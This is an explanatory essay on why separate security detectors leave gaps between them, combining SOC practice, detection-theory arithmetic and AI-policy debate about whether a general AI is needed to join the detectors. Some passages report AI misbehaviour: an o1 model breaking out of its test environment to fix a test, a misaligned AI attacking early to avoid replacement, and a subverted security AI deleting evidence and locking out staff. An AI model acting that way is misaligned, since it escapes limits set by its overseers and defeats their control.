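# Gaps Between Specialized Security Tools, and Whether Closing Them Needs General AI

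## Specialized detectors and the kinds of gap between them

Organizations defend their computer systems with many separate detection tools, most of which watch one kind of activity, such as email, logins or cloud storage. An intruder who acts in several of these areas may never give any one tool enough evidence to raise an alarm. The open questions are how much this separation helps intruders, and whether connecting the tools requires general AI (roughly, a system that can reason across fields as a person does), human analysts, or only another narrow program.

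### What a detector does

A detector reads a stream of records about computer activity, called telemetry, and raises an alert when something in the stream looks like an attack. A laptop, for example, produces a record each time a program starts, and a login service produces one each time somebody enters a password. Some detectors compare the records with signatures, the patterns that known attacks leave behind. Others use anomaly detection, which means they build a model of normal activity and flag departures from it. *Large Language Models for Security Operations Centers* (Habibzadeh, Fevzi and Ebrahimi Atani, 2025) names Snort and Suricata, two open-source network monitors, as tools that rely mainly on signatures. It describes a similar tool, Zeek, as capable of anomaly detection, which makes it more useful against attacks that nobody has seen before.

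Both methods produce false positives, which are alerts set off by harmless activity, and false negatives, which are attacks that set off no alert. In *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) interviewed 21 practitioners from seven security teams, who distinguished outright false alarms from what they called benign triggers. In a benign trigger, the detector finds exactly what its rule describes, such as an outdated version of Java, but the organization knows about it and keeps it because an old system needs it. The practitioners put most of their false positives in this class. The rule worked in these cases, but the detector's telemetry lacked a fact about the organization. Missing facts of this kind also cause some of the problems at the boundaries between tools.

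### Why each tool watches so little

Detectors are specialized partly because they work with different data. *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?* (Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues, 2026) uses alerts from four widespread open-source systems, which differ in what they cover. Falco deals mainly with events from Linux machines and cloud services, Suricata with network traffic, and the Sigma rules concentrate on Windows. A network monitor receives packets with addresses but seldom an employee's name, while a login service has the name but no record of what the person does after the password check. Writing good rules for each type of record also takes its own expertise, so vendors specialize.

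Purchasing history accounts for the rest. Kevin Curran, a professor of cybersecurity at Ulster University, describes in ITPro's *Tool sprawl* how a company buys one product to satisfy a regulation, a second after an intrusion, and a third because a salesperson was persuasive. Mergers bring in more. The result, a collection of security products that share little data, is usually called tool sprawl. Each purchase may be sensible and may close the weakness the buyer had in mind, but it also adds a boundary where the new product stops and an older one should begin.

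### From the tool to the analyst

In larger organizations, a security operations center (SOC) reviews the alerts, investigates and responds. The alerts usually reach the SOC through a security information and event management (SIEM) system, which the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025) defines as software that collects, centralizes and analyses log data from across a network. In the process Alahmadi and colleagues describe, collectors pull in logs and alerts from each tool, and the SIEM converts them to one format, a step engineers call normalization. Correlation rules then search for suspicious combinations, such as a run of failed logins on a server followed by a successful one. A match produces an alarm, which the SIEM ranks and shows to an analyst, who decides whether it is a false positive or should be escalated.

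A joining layer combines the output of several detectors. It can be a person, a fixed program or an AI model. In most SOCs today, it is the SIEM's correlation rules plus the analyst who reads the result.

Analysts typically work in tiers. The first tier, often junior, throws out false positives and passes the harder cases up. The second tier investigates those cases in depth and repairs the damage. The third tier handles major incidents and hunts for intruders whom no alert has revealed. This arrangement saves money because junior staff are cheaper and most alerts come to nothing, as Prophet Security's *SOC Tiers Explained* points out. Prophet Security, which sells AI tools for this work, adds that escalation criteria are often subjective and that context gets lost in the handoffs. Tiers are only a common pattern. *11 Strategies of a World-Class Cybersecurity Operations Center* (2022), a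 handbook from the American non-profit research organization MITRE, notes that there are thousands of SOCs around the world and that no two are organized exactly alike.

The queue is the weak point of the route. Real attacks make up such a small share of events that even accurate detectors produce mostly false alerts, and analysts flooded with these begin to miss real alerts or handle them late, a decline known as alert fatigue. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) lists three habits that analysts fall into, each of which creates a blind spot. They suppress whole classes of alert, skim by severity, and rely too heavily on the tools' scores. Collecting less data would shorten the queue but miss evidence. The Australian Cyber Security Centre finds that teams more often err by collecting too much.

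### One intrusion and four detectors

Suppose an intruder gets an employee's password by sending a deceptive email, logs in to the employee's account, runs an ordinary administration program on a company computer, and copies files from the company's cloud storage. Four detectors cover these steps.

| Detector | What reaches it | Why no alert follows |
|---|---|---|
| Email filter | One message with a link, from a sender with no bad record | A great many legitimate messages look the same |
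| Login monitor | The right user name and the right password, from an unfamiliar place | Employees travel, change phones and work from home |
| Endpoint detector, which runs on laptops and servers | A legitimate program that a valid user has started | The program is not malware, and administrators use it every day |
| Cloud storage monitor | A valid account opening files that it has permission to open | People copy files from the service all day long |

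It is reasonable for each detector not to raise an alert, given the evidence available to it. If the designers lowered the thresholds so that every unfamiliar login raised an alert, the first-tier queue would fill with false alarms from legitimate users, such as travelling salespeople.

The example is simple but realistic. The security company CrowdStrike uses the term cross-domain attack for an intrusion that spans identity, endpoint and cloud. According to its *Cross-Domain Attacks* (2024), these intrusions usually start with stolen credentials, which the intruder uses to pass for an employee. CrowdStrike (2026) reports that 82% of its detections in 2025 involved no malware. That figure covers only what one vendor detected, not all intrusions, and CrowdStrike sells a platform that joins these domains. But the Australian Cyber Security Centre, a government agency, also warns that intruders'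 use of legitimate tools, known as living off the land, is difficult to identify and prevent.

The four records are more troubling together. An odd email arrives, and within the hour there is a login from a new place, then a program this employee has never used, then the copying. To connect them, a joining layer needs all four records, a way to match them to one person, and some idea of what that person normally does. It can still be wrong, because an honest employee in the first week of a new job might leave much the same trail.

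### Four kinds of boundary gap

A boundary gap is a weakness that exists because two tools, or a tool and a team, divide the work. Many writers call it a "seam". For example, the vendor's text in The Hacker News' *Cross-Domain Attacks* (2025) describes adversaries exploiting the seams between identity, endpoint and cloud. "Seam" covers at least four kinds of fault, which need different repairs.

A coverage gap is an area that no tool monitors. The Australian Cyber Security Centre gives the example of an organization with 12 servers that run Active Directory, the Windows service that manages accounts and logins. Only ten of them send logs to the SIEM, so it can't detect what happens on the other two, however good its rules are.

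An interpretation gap occurs when two tools read the same thing differently. One product may label the address a connection came from "src_ip" and another "sourceAddress", and a rule that searches for the first label will miss the second. Timestamps can cause the same problem. If the login monitor records local time and the storage monitor records universal time, a rule that looks for both events within one hour will fail to pair them in a city ten hours ahead. Matching names is harder still. The cross-vendor part of *Open Security Benchmark* (2026), a set of test tasks for AI agents in enterprise defense, has no shared schema or common key connecting the products' records, so the agent has to work out which accounts belong to the same person.

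A correlation gap remains even when every tool is monitoring and the records agree, because each tool has only part of the evidence. In an example from Uetz and colleagues, a PDF reader crashes, someone creates a new user, and a lot of data leaves the network. None of these events alone justifies an analyst's time, but on one machine within one day, they may mean that malware has got in and is sending data out. Uetz and colleagues study risk-based alerting, in which a fixed program adds up such weak alerts for each machine or user and calls an analyst only when the total passes a threshold. The program can add up only what the detectors have reported, so if the four detectors of the running example raise no alerts, not even minor ones, the joining layer has to go back to the telemetry.

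The last gap is the response gap, in which a tool detects an attack but nobody acts on the alert. In 2013 intruders stole customers' card data from the American retailer Target. As Alahmadi and colleagues recount, a detector that Target had installed months earlier for $1.6 million found the malware and raised an alarm. The SOC in Bangalore escalated the alarm to the SOC in Minneapolis, which ignored it. The detector could have deleted the file automatically, but Target's security staff had turned that feature off. Such caution is common because false positives have made SOCs wary of any automatic action that might interrupt the business.

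One intrusion can pass through several of these gaps. If the storage monitor in the running example identifies accounts by number and the login monitor identifies them by email address, that interpretation gap prevents the correlation gap from being closed.

### Gaps and plain holes

Not every missed attack is due to a boundary gap, and people often confuse these gaps with flaws in a single tool. A rough test is whether a perfect version of one tool, given only the records it already receives, would have caught the attack. If so, the flaw is within that tool's own domain, and the solution is a better tool. For example, if the deceptive email in the running example had matched a fraud described in the filter's own rules, but a bug had let it through, fixing the bug would have stopped the intrusion at its first step without a joining layer.

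The test does not always give a clear answer. A login monitor that also received employees' travel bookings might catch the thief, but it would then be joining some of the data itself.

*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) compares several detection methods on logs from many systems and finds that linking signals helps with some attacks but not others. Attacks that stay inside one layer of the system, such as a single running program, need no correlation because a signature on one request to the operating system is enough. A graph that links signals helps most with attacks that leave a weak signal in each of several layers. But three types of data theft show up only as an unusual volume in one source, for instance when someone reads an entire database table. No method that kept within a workable number of alerts caught any of them. A model of which actions normally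 follow one another found 40% of the cases of one type and 20% of another, but it produced 14,000 false positives a day. The evidence for these thefts was already in one place, so more connections between tools would not have helped. Companies that sell integrated platforms have an interest in attributing such misses to gaps between tools.

### Lambert's lists and graphs

The best-known wording of the boundary problem comes from John Lambert, who works on security at Microsoft: "Defenders think in lists. Attackers think in graphs." He added that attackers win as long as this is true. The line started as a tweet, according to Rapid7's *The Dangers Of Linear Thinking* (2016), and became a blog post that Microsoft published on 26 April 2015.

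Microsoft's *Defenders think in lists. Attackers think in graphs* describes a network as a graph, a set of points and the connections between them. The points are computers and accounts, and the connections are the ways in which control of one gives control of another. If Bob administers a critical server from a workstation, anyone who controls the workstation can take over his account and then the server, so the workstation needs as much protection as the server does. An inventory that ranks machines by importance will rank the workstation low. People now quote the post's title about detectors, extending its argument to alerts by analogy. A SIEM queue is also a list, which analysts clear one row at a time, while an intrusion is a path through accounts and machines.

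Lambert later made the connection to detection directly in *Changing the physics of cyber defense*, a follow-up that Microsoft published in December 2025. It describes components that each keep their own "siloed logs", from which the defender must reconstruct the "red thread" of an intruder's activity. In Lambert's account, most defenders still work with tables ten years after the first post.

The idea was older than Lambert's 2015 post, which closes with a reading list of earlier research papers on attack graphs. His remark was short and a little unfair, and it caught on. Speakers at the t2 security conference built a talk on it that same year, *If attackers think in graphs, why can't we?* (2015). A year later Andy Robbins and two colleagues released BloodHound, a free program that made the point visible by mapping the paths an intruder could use to take over a corporate network. Robbins,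 in *How Graphs Changed The Way Hackers Attack*, opens with Lambert's line and says that the program finds in seconds what used to take days or weeks by hand. Microsoft's own staff have continued to use the line. Gonzales, in *Inside Microsoft's Real-Time War Against Cybersecurity Threats*, quotes it from a Microsoft speaker at the Black Hat conference.

Lambert's remark is weak evidence because he measured nothing, and it is too sweeping. JupiterOne's *Preliminary research on attack surface reveals use cases*, from a company with an interest in graph-based analysis, concedes that basics such as a second login factor and database encryption greatly reduce what an attacker can reach. Defenders can work through those as a checklist. But JupiterOne maintains that some attack paths stay hidden without a model of how the assets connect. Lambert also thought that defenders could have the advantage,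 because they can have full information about their own network while an intruder has to learn it piece by piece. The 2015 post recommends drawing the graph and pruning it, and BloodHound showed that an ordinary program can do this. Only the 2025 post brings in AI, as a second user of the graph alongside the human analyst.

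## General AI, human analysts or a narrow joining layer: the three answers

If no detector records the whole of an intrusion, someone or something has to combine the records of several. Writers on security and AI give three answers about what that joining layer must be: a general AI, human analysts working with narrow tools, or another narrow program. They disagree partly because people use "general AI" for anything from a chatbot to a machine that outperforms every expert.

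### The case for a general defender

Few people have written out the argument for general AI in full. Its parts come from papers on hacking and from a long debate about rogue AI, and they fit together like this:

1. Attackers choose where to strike, so they can look for the weakest point.
2. A general attacker, whether a person or an AI, can combine steps in several domains into one attack.
3. Narrow tools, each watching one domain, leave gaps at the boundaries.
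4. Closing those gaps takes an understanding of every domain at once.
5. So the defender must be general too.

*Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) gives a mathematical version of the idea that attackers pick the spot. It models security as a game in which one side commits to a move and the other responds. The paper deals with software that contains a language model. Such software has to interpret whatever text it receives, so the list of possible attacks may never end. If the list is endless, the defender can eventually cover any particular attack, but some attack is always open. For example, if a team repairs one weakness a day, weakness number 1,000 is closed from day 1,000 onwards, but on that day number 1,001 is still open, and an attacker who is free to choose needs only that one. The same is true of a brilliant defender who works at a finite pace. This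 is a reason to expect gaps, but not a reason to think that a general AI would close them all.

In the hacking literature, *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the claim that attackers can combine domains. Zhuo and colleagues expect AI agents to get in through neglected software and then move on to more sensitive systems, producing "cross-domain compromise chains". Their reasoning is mostly about cost. Tailored attacks used to need scarce experts, so criminals saved them for valuable targets. With AI agents, attackers can try thousands of targets cheaply and make money even if most attempts fail. The paper concludes that defense at human scale is insufficient. It proposes that defenders build hacking agents, keep them inside audited test networks, and use what they learn to train agents that can only defend.

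Zhuo and colleagues also say that these agents do not need to be expert hackers. That weakens the link to generality, because an attacker can be cheap to run and work nonstop without understanding every domain. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (February 2026) likewise found that AI had so far mostly sped up or scaled existing kinds of attack and had seldom created new ones. Human intruders were already crossing domains with stolen passwords, as CrowdStrike's cases show. So the second step is plausible even without AI on the attacker's side, and AI mainly adds speed and volume.

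*Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) uses "domain" in a wider sense. It describes a rogue AI as a "novel class of threat actor" that might combine cyber and biological weapons, and notes that defense planners think about hostile states and human groups. The boundary is then between a network monitor and a disease surveillance system, which may belong to different government agencies and share no alert queue.

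Eliezer Yudkowsky states the most extreme version in *AGI Ruin*, an essay about artificial general intelligence on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's website. He expects that within two years of one developer being able to build an AI that could destroy the world, five others will be able to as well. He argues that a developer who sticks to weak, safe systems doesn't stop the others, so something else must, which he calls a pivotal use. His example, which he says he does not advocate, is an AI that burns all the advanced chips in the world. He writes that there are "no pivotal weak uses" because any system that could do this would itself be dangerous.

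Yudkowsky doesn't recommend general AI as a defender, though people sometimes take this as a case for it. He thinks that weak AI can't protect the world and that strong AI, built with present methods, would kill everyone. He is also talking about preventing other people from building AGI, which is very different from noticing that an odd login and a large download belong together. Even if he is right about the world, a company might need only a fixed program for its alerts.

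Two parts of the argument need more support than these writers give. First, "an understanding of every domain at once" may mean only that records from every domain arrive in one place, which is a matter of data integration. Or it may mean that whoever reads the records has expert knowledge of email, identity, laptops and cloud storage together, which is a much stronger requirement. Second, the need for a general defender does not by itself imply a need for general AI, because a team of human analysts is already general. The argument for AI also needs the premise that people are too slow or too few, which Zhuo and colleagues add.

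*Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025) disputes the idea that a flood of AI attackers would overwhelm ordinary defenses. Its models suggest that a few more layers of defense, or slightly better ones, may hold off exponentially more independent attackers. If each layer stops nine attackers in ten and the layers fail independently, the expected number of *N* attackers who get through *L* layers is *N* × 0.1^*L*. With three layers, about one attacker in a thousand gets through, and doubling the layers to six keeps the expected number at one even with a million attackers. The paper calls its models simplifications, and independence is a strong assumption. In the running example, a single stolen password made the intruder look legitimate to the login monitor, the endpoint detector and the storage monitor, so all three layers failed together.

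### Narrow tools with people in charge

Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025) gives the fullest argument for letting tools monitor and people decide, although it covers AI policy as a whole rather than SOCs. Aguirre, a physics professor, wants governments to close off AI that combines high levels of autonomy, generality and intelligence, unless its developers can guarantee that it is safe. He considers a system strongly autonomous if it carries out many-step tasks or complex real-world actions without much human oversight, or could easily be made to. A strongly general system can do a wide range of tasks, including ones it wasn't trained for, and a strongly intelligent one matches human experts at what it does best.

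A self-driving car is autonomous but narrow. AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins at expert level but does nothing else. Aguirre rates GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 language model, as general but neither autonomous nor expert. In March 2025, he thought only humans combined autonomy, generality and expert ability. He fears machines that have all three because they could replace people wholesale and would be very hard to control.

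He wants tool AI instead. In the essay's ninth chapter, *Engineering the future*, he says that people should be "deeply and centrally involved" in what such a system does and should not delegate key decisions to it. He recommends a national program to rewrite existing software in a form that engineers can prove secure, with AI tools doing much of the work. Unlike better detection, this would help against a cross-domain intruder by leaving fewer weaknesses to exploit, though it would do little about an employee who types a password into a fake page. In a footnote, he also responds to the idea of a general defender. He says "good" AI could perhaps contain self-reproducing rogue agents, but only if people gave it huge authority, which he regards as another way of losing control.

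Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, proposes something similar for governments in *The Hopium Wars* (2024). He defines tool AI as "AI that we can control and that helps us accomplish specific goals", and argues that it can deliver almost everything people want from AI. One commenter pointed out that the definition doesn't exclude agents, so it amounts to "build AI safely" under a new name. Another thought the strategy was uncompetitive, and a third thought a harmless assistant could still help someone build a harmful one. Tegmark answered that developers would have to prove their products controllable, and that reasonable standards would ban fully unrestricted assistants. Under his definition, software that handles alerts unattended overnight could count as a tool if its owners could show they controlled it. Aguirre's definition would at least raise a question about its autonomy.

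The standard objection to tool AI is that it won't remain a tool. Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous essayist, argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that a system whose every action needs human approval will be less capable and less valuable than one that acts and learns for itself. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, adds that training for effectiveness tends to produce agent-like behavior, and that AI companies pursue it because customers want it. It cites o1, an OpenAI model that broke out of its test environment to repair a faulty test. A SOC could have a reason to prefer an agent, since an intruder can keep copying files while an analyst reads a request to lock an account. But this is a prediction about what buyers will choose, and it doesn't establish whether human approval makes a SOC miss more attacks.

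Many security staff would want to keep that approval, since they are as wary of automatic action as Target's team was. Readers of a 2024 essay, *Access to powerful AI might make computer security radically easier*, raised similar doubts. One expected that year's models to break things constantly, even without anyone trying to fool them. Another wrote that AI is no help without the right logs, which many organizations don't collect because of the volume. A third compared a very powerful security AI to an immune system that can turn on the body, since an intruder who subverted it could delete evidence and lock out the staff who noticed. These are forum comments, and the first is dated because models have improved a lot since 2024, but the worry about subversion grows with the AI's power.

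Aguirre also calculates in his essay that if a task takes 20 steps and each must go right, each step has to be 97% reliable for the whole task to succeed about half the time. He uses this to show how reliable people are, but it applies equally to an agent that investigates an alert unattended in 20 steps, unless the agent can catch its own mistakes along the way.

### Joining as a bounded task

Others doubt that joining security tools takes a general mind, human or artificial. Eric Drexler, an engineer and writer on AI, has proposed an AI services model, in which many services, each with a bounded task, together supply the range of abilities that people usually expect from one general agent. On this view, a joining layer is one more service. A commenter in the discussion *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* quotes Drexler as saying that he doesn't dismiss worries about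 agents and that "their importance is assumed, not debated." His view is that people can get wide-ranging abilities without building a dangerous agent, though such agents may still exist.

In *AI Tools for Existential Security*, Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt (2025) recommend speeding up particular AI applications that reduce catastrophic risk, including tools for information security and systems that monitor for dangerous pathogens. They think even a small speedup could matter, such as when a protective tool arrives just before the threat it protects against. They don't discuss joining detectors, but their criteria for choosing what to automate suit the question well. They say a task should be feasible, frequent enough to be worth scaling up, and self-contained, "with clear inputs and outputs".

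Joining alerts is a frequent task, but whether it is self-contained depends on the case. In the running example, the inputs could be four records and a table that matches accounts to people, and the output could be a yes or no to waking an analyst. One rule would be enough: raise an alarm if the same person logs in from a new place, starts a program for the first time and copies an unusual number of files, all within an hour. The risk-based alerting that Uetz and colleagues study is a more flexible program of the same sort. Such a rule can't account for facts that none of the four detectors records, such as the new job or the business trip that would explain an honest employee's trail. If the right answer depends on anything that anyone in the company might know, the task no longer has clear inputs. Engineers can also connect the travel system and the personnel files, and each connection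 is a modest job, but somebody has to think of it beforehand, and an intruder can take a path that nobody thought of.

Aguirre agrees with Drexler on this point. Aguirre's chapter on tool AI recommends composite systems of AI components and ordinary software that people can monitor. He writes that no component would come close to AGI, and that only the whole system would be both highly general and highly capable. Such a system still needs a dispatcher to decide which component to consult and which to believe when two conflict. The dispatcher may be a fixed table, a person or a language model, so the argument about generality now applies to this one part of the system.

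The 2024 essay on powerful AI and computer security gives that role to a general model with a restricted job. The model might check each command an employee types, blocking the alarming ones and flagging the merely odd ones, or it might investigate alerts that nobody has time for. Engineers could make it harder to trick by withholding any text that the suspect program was free to write. One reader raised an older dilemma about such proposals, that a system may be either too weak to do the job or too strong to trust. Whether a system can be both strong enough and trustworthy enough depends heavily on what kind of generality the job needs.

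### Three meanings of "general AI"

Aguirre's essay grades AI systems along a continuum from narrow AI to superintelligence. Three of these grades matter for a joining layer.

| Meaning | Aguirre's nearest grade | What it would do in the running example | What its advocates must show |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose model | General-purpose AI, which adapts to tasks outside its specific training | Read the four records when a program hands them over, and give an opinion | Fixed rules miss combinations that a widely read model notices |
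| Human-level agent | Expert-competitive AI, with expert skill at most tasks and limited autonomy | Fetch the records itself, follow up leads and propose or take action | Human analysts are too slow, too few or too expensive |
| Superhuman autonomous agent | Full AGI and superintelligence | Run the whole defense, faster than anyone could review it | Attackers of the same kind are coming, and nothing weaker will stop them |

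If "general AI" means general-purpose models, the argument leads to the modest recommendation of putting one behind a SIEM. Such models already exist, and using one this way doesn't require anyone to hand over control. An advocate of the services model could readily accept this and call the general-purpose model a service.

Human analysts already have the generality that the argument requires, so proposing a human-level agent raises a question of staffing. If analysts miss cross-domain attacks, they may never have received the records, or they may have had only four minutes to read them. An agent would help if the problem was time, but without the records it would miss the same attacks.

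The third meaning changes the attacker as well as the defender. A superhuman agent isn't needed to catch a thief with a stolen password. It matters only against an opponent that a good human team with good tools couldn't stop, and people disagree about whether such an opponent would appear first. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* argues that a misaligned AI that expects its developers to replace it may attack early, despite poor odds, because waiting means certain defeat. Some of the first threats would then be at or below the level of humanity's abilities, and weaker defenses would have a chance to work. Yudkowsky doesn't expect practice against such early threats to help much, because he thinks the dangerous systems will come later and allow only one try.

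The meaning of "general AI" often changes partway through arguments about whether security needs it. Even if a language model reads a company's alerts better than its rules do, that is no evidence that only an autonomous superhuman agent can defend the company.

### Where a language model falls under Aguirre's test

Aguirre's scheme allows some general systems in the joining role, though it restricts more than just systems that combine all three properties. A system that is strong in one property faces no requirements during training and, depending on its use, may need a safety case (a documented argument that the risk is acceptable) before deployment. With two strong properties, the developer must register the training with a national authority, and deployment requires a safety case and independent audits. With all three, the authority must approve a safety plan before training begins, and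 the requirements for the finished system include a kill switch that nobody can remove. Whatever its properties, no model may exceed 10^27 arithmetic operations in training, or 10^20 per second in use, until an international agreement lifts this ceiling.

GPT-4 as a joining layer would fall in the one-property tier by Aguirre's own examples. A model with expert-level reasoning that only comments on alerts would fall one tier higher, where it would be lawful but would require paperwork. Developers of "passive" systems would also not face the strict liability that he wants for systems with the full combination of properties.

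Aguirre counts a system as autonomous rather than passive if people could easily make it act on its own, even if its present owner doesn't let it. A SOC that uses a model only to write summaries might therefore not get the lighter treatment if other customers run the same model as an agent. Its claim would be even weaker if it let the model lock accounts without asking. Aguirre also suggests extra scrutiny for especially risky uses, however narrow, such as an expert virology system. A regulator might take a similar view of a model that holds a map of every weakness in a hospital's network.

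### Which evidence bears on which step

| Claim | Evidence that can test it | A finding that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers seek out the weak points between tools | Investigations of real intrusions | Most intruders get in and finish through a flaw inside one tool's domain |
| One attacker can combine several domains | Investigations of real intrusions | Attacks seldom leave the domain where they began |
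| Narrow tools leave gaps at the boundaries | Detection theory, measurements inside SOCs, laboratory tests | The misses would remain after every record reached one place |
| Closing the gaps takes an understanding of every domain at once | Detection theory, laboratory tests of narrow methods, the record of other fields | A fixed program catches the same attacks from short messages sent by each detector |
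| The defender must be general | Trials of analysts and models, the record of other fields | A narrow joining layer keeps up with analysts and models on attacks that its designers hadn't foreseen |

The last finding is the hardest to get, because whoever builds a test has usually foreseen the attacks in it. Investigations cover real intruders, but only those who were eventually caught. Trials of the joining layer have begun to produce results for human analysts and general-purpose models. No comparable trial exists for a superhuman agent, because nobody can yet stage an attack by an opponent that outperforms every human expert in every field.

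## What detection theory says about separate detectors

The argument for a general defender includes two partly mathematical claims, that separate narrow tools leave gaps at their boundaries and that closing those gaps takes an understanding of every domain at once. Both can be checked with simple arithmetic from detection theory, the part of statistics that deals with telling signals from noise. However, the arithmetic rests on assumptions that real networks only partly meet.

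### Why an accurate detector raises mostly false alerts

Suppose a company's systems produce 100,000 events a day, 10 of which belong to attacks. The base rate is then 0.01%, a rate also measured inside security teams. A detector that catches 90% of the attacks and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless events would raise 9 true alerts and about 1,000 false ones. Its precision, the share of its alerts that are real, would be 9 in 1,009, or about 0.9%. At five minutes per alert, an analyst would need about 84 hours to review one day's alerts.

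Most people guess a much higher precision because they overlook how rare attacks are, a mistake statisticians call the base-rate fallacy. Stefan Axelsson's 2000 paper *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* applies this fallacy to security. It begins with a medical test that is right 99% of the time and a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because the few errors among the many healthy people outnumber the sick.

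Axelsson then imagines a small site with a few dozen workstations and two intrusions a day. Its computers write a million log records daily, which he groups into 100,000 events. For two-thirds of its alerts to be real, even a detector that catches every intrusion can wrongly flag no more than about one harmless event in 100,000. At one in 1,000, the site gets 100 false alarms a day and only about 2% of the alerts are real. The detection rate matters much less. At the stricter false alarm rate, catching 70% of intrusions instead of all of them lowers the share of real alerts only from 66% to 58%. Axelsson concludes that false alarms limit an intrusion detector's performance, and several of the systems whose published results he compared had false alarm rates 10 to 1,000 times his limit.

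He guessed the number of intrusions. Nobody had yet run experiments on how many false alarms security staff will tolerate, so he relied on studies of power stations and paper mills, which suggested that most operators lose faith in an alarm well before half of its warnings are false. He also left open how several tools should work together and how to make sure that combining them does not lower overall security.

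### Combining weak alerts

Suppose an event is one hour of activity by one employee, and a login monitor, an endpoint detector and a cloud storage monitor all cover it. Each catches 90% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless hours. The joining layer can be set to call an analyst when at least one, at least two or all three of them fire.

| Rule | True alerts, out of 10 attacks | False alerts | Precision |
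|---|---|---|---|
| One detector alone | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| Any of the three fires | 10 | 2,970 | 0.3% |
| At least two fire | 9.7 | 30 | 25% |
| All three fire | 7.3 | 0.1 | 99% |

A company that buys two more products and sends every alert to the same queue gets the results in the "any of the three" row, catching one more attack a day but tripling the analysts' work. If it instead requires all three products to flag an event, it misses about a quarter of the attacks (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729), but false alerts almost vanish, because all three wrongly flag a harmless event together only once in a million times. This gain comes entirely from counting the alerts together, since no detector has improved.

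Likelihood ratios give the same result and show why it works. A likelihood ratio measures how many times more often evidence appears in attacks than in harmless activity. Here, the ratio is 0.9/0.01 = 90 for an alert and 0.1/0.99, or about 0.1, for a detector's silence. The odds of an attack start at 10 to 99,990, roughly 1 to 10,000, and each piece of evidence multiplies them by its ratio. One alert raises them to 90 to 10,000, the same 0.9% as before. Three alerts multiply them by 729,000, raising them to about 73 to 1. Two alerts and a silence leave about 12 harmless events for every attack. Multiplying ratios is equivalent to adding their logarithms, so a simple program can assign points to each alert and compare the total with a threshold, which is roughly how risk-based alerting works.

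The multiplication is valid only if the detectors' errors are independent given the truth, meaning that among attacks, and separately among harmless events, a mistake by one detector makes a mistake by another neither more nor less likely. This assumption fails when, for example, an employee on a business trip logs in from abroad, starts an unfamiliar conferencing program and downloads a folder of presentations, setting off all three detectors for the same innocent reason. If one harmless event in 1,000 is of this kind, the "all three" rule produces about 100 false alerts a day instead of 0.1, and its precision drops from 99% to 7%.

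The alerts must also belong to the same person or machine. If the joining layer has to match the login record to the laptop and the laptop to the storage account, and each match succeeds four times in five, it assembles all three alerts for only about 4.7 of the 10 attacks. Timing can also separate alerts from the same intrusion, since a rule that counts by the clock hour will not connect a login at 10:50 with copying at 11:10. Axelsson avoided this problem by defining an event as ten log records, and he acknowledged that a fuller study would need different units for different kinds of intrusion.

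### When neither detector can succeed alone

Combining alerts from separate detectors can't reveal an attack if no detector raises an alert. Suppose the endpoint detector records each minute whether a program on an employee's laptop is busy or idle, and the storage monitor records whether the employee's account reads more or fewer files than usual. In normal use, each record looks like a series of fair coin tosses, and the two series are unrelated. In an attack, the program does the copying, so the two readings match every minute. Each series alone still looks like coin tosses, so neither detector has grounds for an alert.

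Neither detector can distinguish an attack from normal use with its own series, because every run of readings is equally likely in both. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, however many readings the detector collects. A program that has both series only needs to check whether they match. They always match in an attack, but in normal use ten independent pairs all match with probability 1/2^10, so the test catches every attack and wrongly flags one harmless event in 1,024. At the base rate above, that means 98 false alerts a day alongside 10 true ones. Ten more minutes of readings would reduce the false alerts to about 0.1 a day.

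This is a pure correlation gap, since no improvement to either detector would close it. A joining layer that receives only alerts can't close it either, because a detector whose evidence never favors an attack has no grounds for raising an alert. The detectors could agree to send something other than a verdict, such as their first reading, and a mismatch would then prove the event harmless. But half of all harmless events would still be mistaken for attacks. Each further reading they send halves the error, so reaching 1 in 1,024 takes all ten. A superhuman AI reading the alerts would do no better than a short script, because the alerts don't contain the information needed to detect the attack. One of the detectors has to share its raw telemetry, either with the other or with a third party that gets both series.

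*Distributed Detection under Stringent Resource Constraints* (Bounhar, Sarkiss and Wigger, 2026) proves a theorem for the general case, in which a sensor makes a long series of observations but can send the decision center only a message whose length becomes negligible relative to the number of observations. The decision center also has its own series. If the hypotheses differ only in whether the two series are related, the chance of mistaking unrelated series for related ones does not fall exponentially as observations accumulate. In the coin example, full sharing halves that chance with every reading.

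When an attack changes what each sensor observes locally, one bit per sensor, like an ordinary alert, is enough. Each sensor reports whether its own readings look normal, and the center gives the all-clear only if both reports are normal. Bounhar and colleagues credit Shalaby and Papamarcou with proving that, in the long run, no other message of negligible length does better. Whether the center needs raw telemetry therefore depends on the attack. One detector can report crude malware with a simple alert, but an intruder who behaves normally in every domain may be visible only in how the domains relate.

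A detector can also send a compressed record, which keeps more than a one-bit alert but less than the full data. The theory of this compression is incomplete. In *Distributed Hypothesis Testing Against Dependence*, Wu and Watanabe (2026) study a case where one side sends a description limited to a fixed number of bits per reading, and normal activity is independent across the two sides. They found exactly how fast the probability of a missed attack falls as readings accumulate, and their formula disproved an earlier conjecture. For arbitrary patterns of normal and hostile behavior, nobody has a usable formula even for two sensors. Engineers who summarize a company's telemetry before sending it on therefore largely have to guess what the summary will lose.

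The coin example is artificial. It proves that such attacks are possible but doesn't show how common they are. Most real intrusions probably leave at least a faint trace in some single domain.

### What sensors should send, and how to combine it

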